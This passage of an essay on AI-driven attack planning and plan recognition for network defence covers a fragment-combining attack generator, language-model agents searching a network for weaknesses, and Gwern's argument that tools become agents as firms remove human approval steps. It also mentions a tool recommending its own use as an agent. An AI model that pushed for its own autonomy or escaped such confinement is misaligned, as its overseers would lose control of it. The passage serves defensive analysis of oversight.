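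Combining fragments can produce attacks that nobody wrote down. If an expert writes ten interchangeable fragments for each of eight steps, the program can combine those 80 fragments into 100 million sequences.

The prototype also helps analysts find events that separate hostile plans from harmless ones. A friendly scanning program may list a network's weaknesses but will never try to exploit one. An attempt to exploit a weakness therefore suggests hostile intent, even if the defender can't tell which attack is under way. In one example, the chosen observations were enough to distinguish all but one of the plans.

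The program can't use a flaw that no analyst has described, so its new attacks are new combinations of known pieces. Kichkaylo and colleagues gave no figures for how well it worked, and they hadn't yet built the part that would reason from observed events back to goals.

Language models can search without such a complete set of fragments. In a time-limited exercise, AISI used them to look for configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems, and they found some. The methods that involved more human work gave more conclusive results.

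Searches like this are becoming affordable. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168, so 100 runs would cost about $17,000. Suppose the attacker uses a similar model, and each run has a 5 per cent chance of finding a particular route. A defender who makes 100 independent runs has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding that route. If the chance per run is only 0.1 per cent, the defender has about a 10 per cent chance of finding it, but an attacker who makes only one run probably won't find it either. The defender therefore doesn't have to find every attack to block the most likely ones. An attacker who has a better model or can make thousands of runs may still find something the defender missed.

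This kind of search is goal-directed. The Astra models tried something and changed their approach based on the result, which is very different from a planner calculating the cost of a hypothetical theft. The argument for open-ended planning is therefore partly right, because with current methods, finding truly new attacks seems to require a system that behaves like an agent. But only its methods need to be open-ended. People can set its goal, limit its budget and confine it to a copy of the network, and the recogniser can be a separate system that learns only from the report.

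Someone has to enforce those limits. AISI ran its Zero Energy tests with no internet connection, but the agents in the July incident had open internet access.

### Do tools turn into agents?

A defender may also be tempted to relax the limits on the recogniser gradually, because each change makes its estimates faster or more accurate. At first the recogniser only estimates probabilities from the events it receives. Then the defender lets it choose which logs to read, gives it tools to query servers and allows it to make a new plan when a query fails. After these changes, the whole system is goal-directed, like a language model that can run its own commands, even if the component that estimates the probabilities hasn't changed.

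Gwern thinks this kind of change is hard to resist. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, who proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could be a tool. Karnofsky's tool works out the best action and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent also carries it out.

Gwern's case is partly economic. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, making the software infinitely fast will only double the overall speed. Suppose a security program takes one minute to analyse an alert and an analyst takes nine minutes to approve a response. Even instant software would cut the total by only 10 per cent. As the software gets faster, the analyst causes a larger share of the delay, and the company has more reason to remove the approval step.

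Gwern also argues that agents will be better at prediction itself. A system that can choose which data to collect, how long to compute and which experiment to run should learn more than one that is limited to a fixed dataset. An agent can also match any tool by not acting, although Gwern notes that it needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

*Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument. A tool looking for the best plan has to consider all its owner's resources, and one of the most useful is the tool itself. So it may recommend that its owner use it as an agent. More recently, *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more like agents, and that companies are building agents because customers want them.

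One weakness in Gwern's case is the broad use of "action", which covers a network concentrating on one part of its input and a program choosing how quickly another program should learn. Such choices can improve a prediction without shaping it to influence staff or intruders, so they don't make a recogniser goal-directed in the way that worries a defender. Gwern's examples of systems that run experiments or earn rewards from the outside world are more relevant.

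Another reply is that language models get much of their ability from predicting a huge, fixed collection of text, so an agent could be a fairly small addition to a predictor that supplies most of its ability. This describes the chatbots of 2023 better than it describes current models, which developers also train heavily on completing tasks. But it suggests that a defender could get much of the benefit of a powerful model by asking it only for predictions.

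Economic pressure doesn't always favour full autonomy. Kichkaylo and colleagues note that automatic responses avoid delays but can harm legitimate users, which is why organisations had mostly limited them to well-known attacks. Companies can also automate only some actions. Trading programs, for example, buy and sell without human approval, but their owners can tightly restrict what they trade and how much. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the move to agents, and lists Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* as an argument that narrow tools will win economically.

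Gwern's economic argument is also about what people will choose to build, and they may build more than they need to predict an attacker. AlphaGo explored by playing simulated games, and a separate program could learn to predict moves from records of those games. A defender could likewise train a recogniser on records from an isolated attack agent, scoring the recogniser only on accuracy. Its training would cover more attacks than past victims had reported, but it could still miss an attack that the agent hadn't found.
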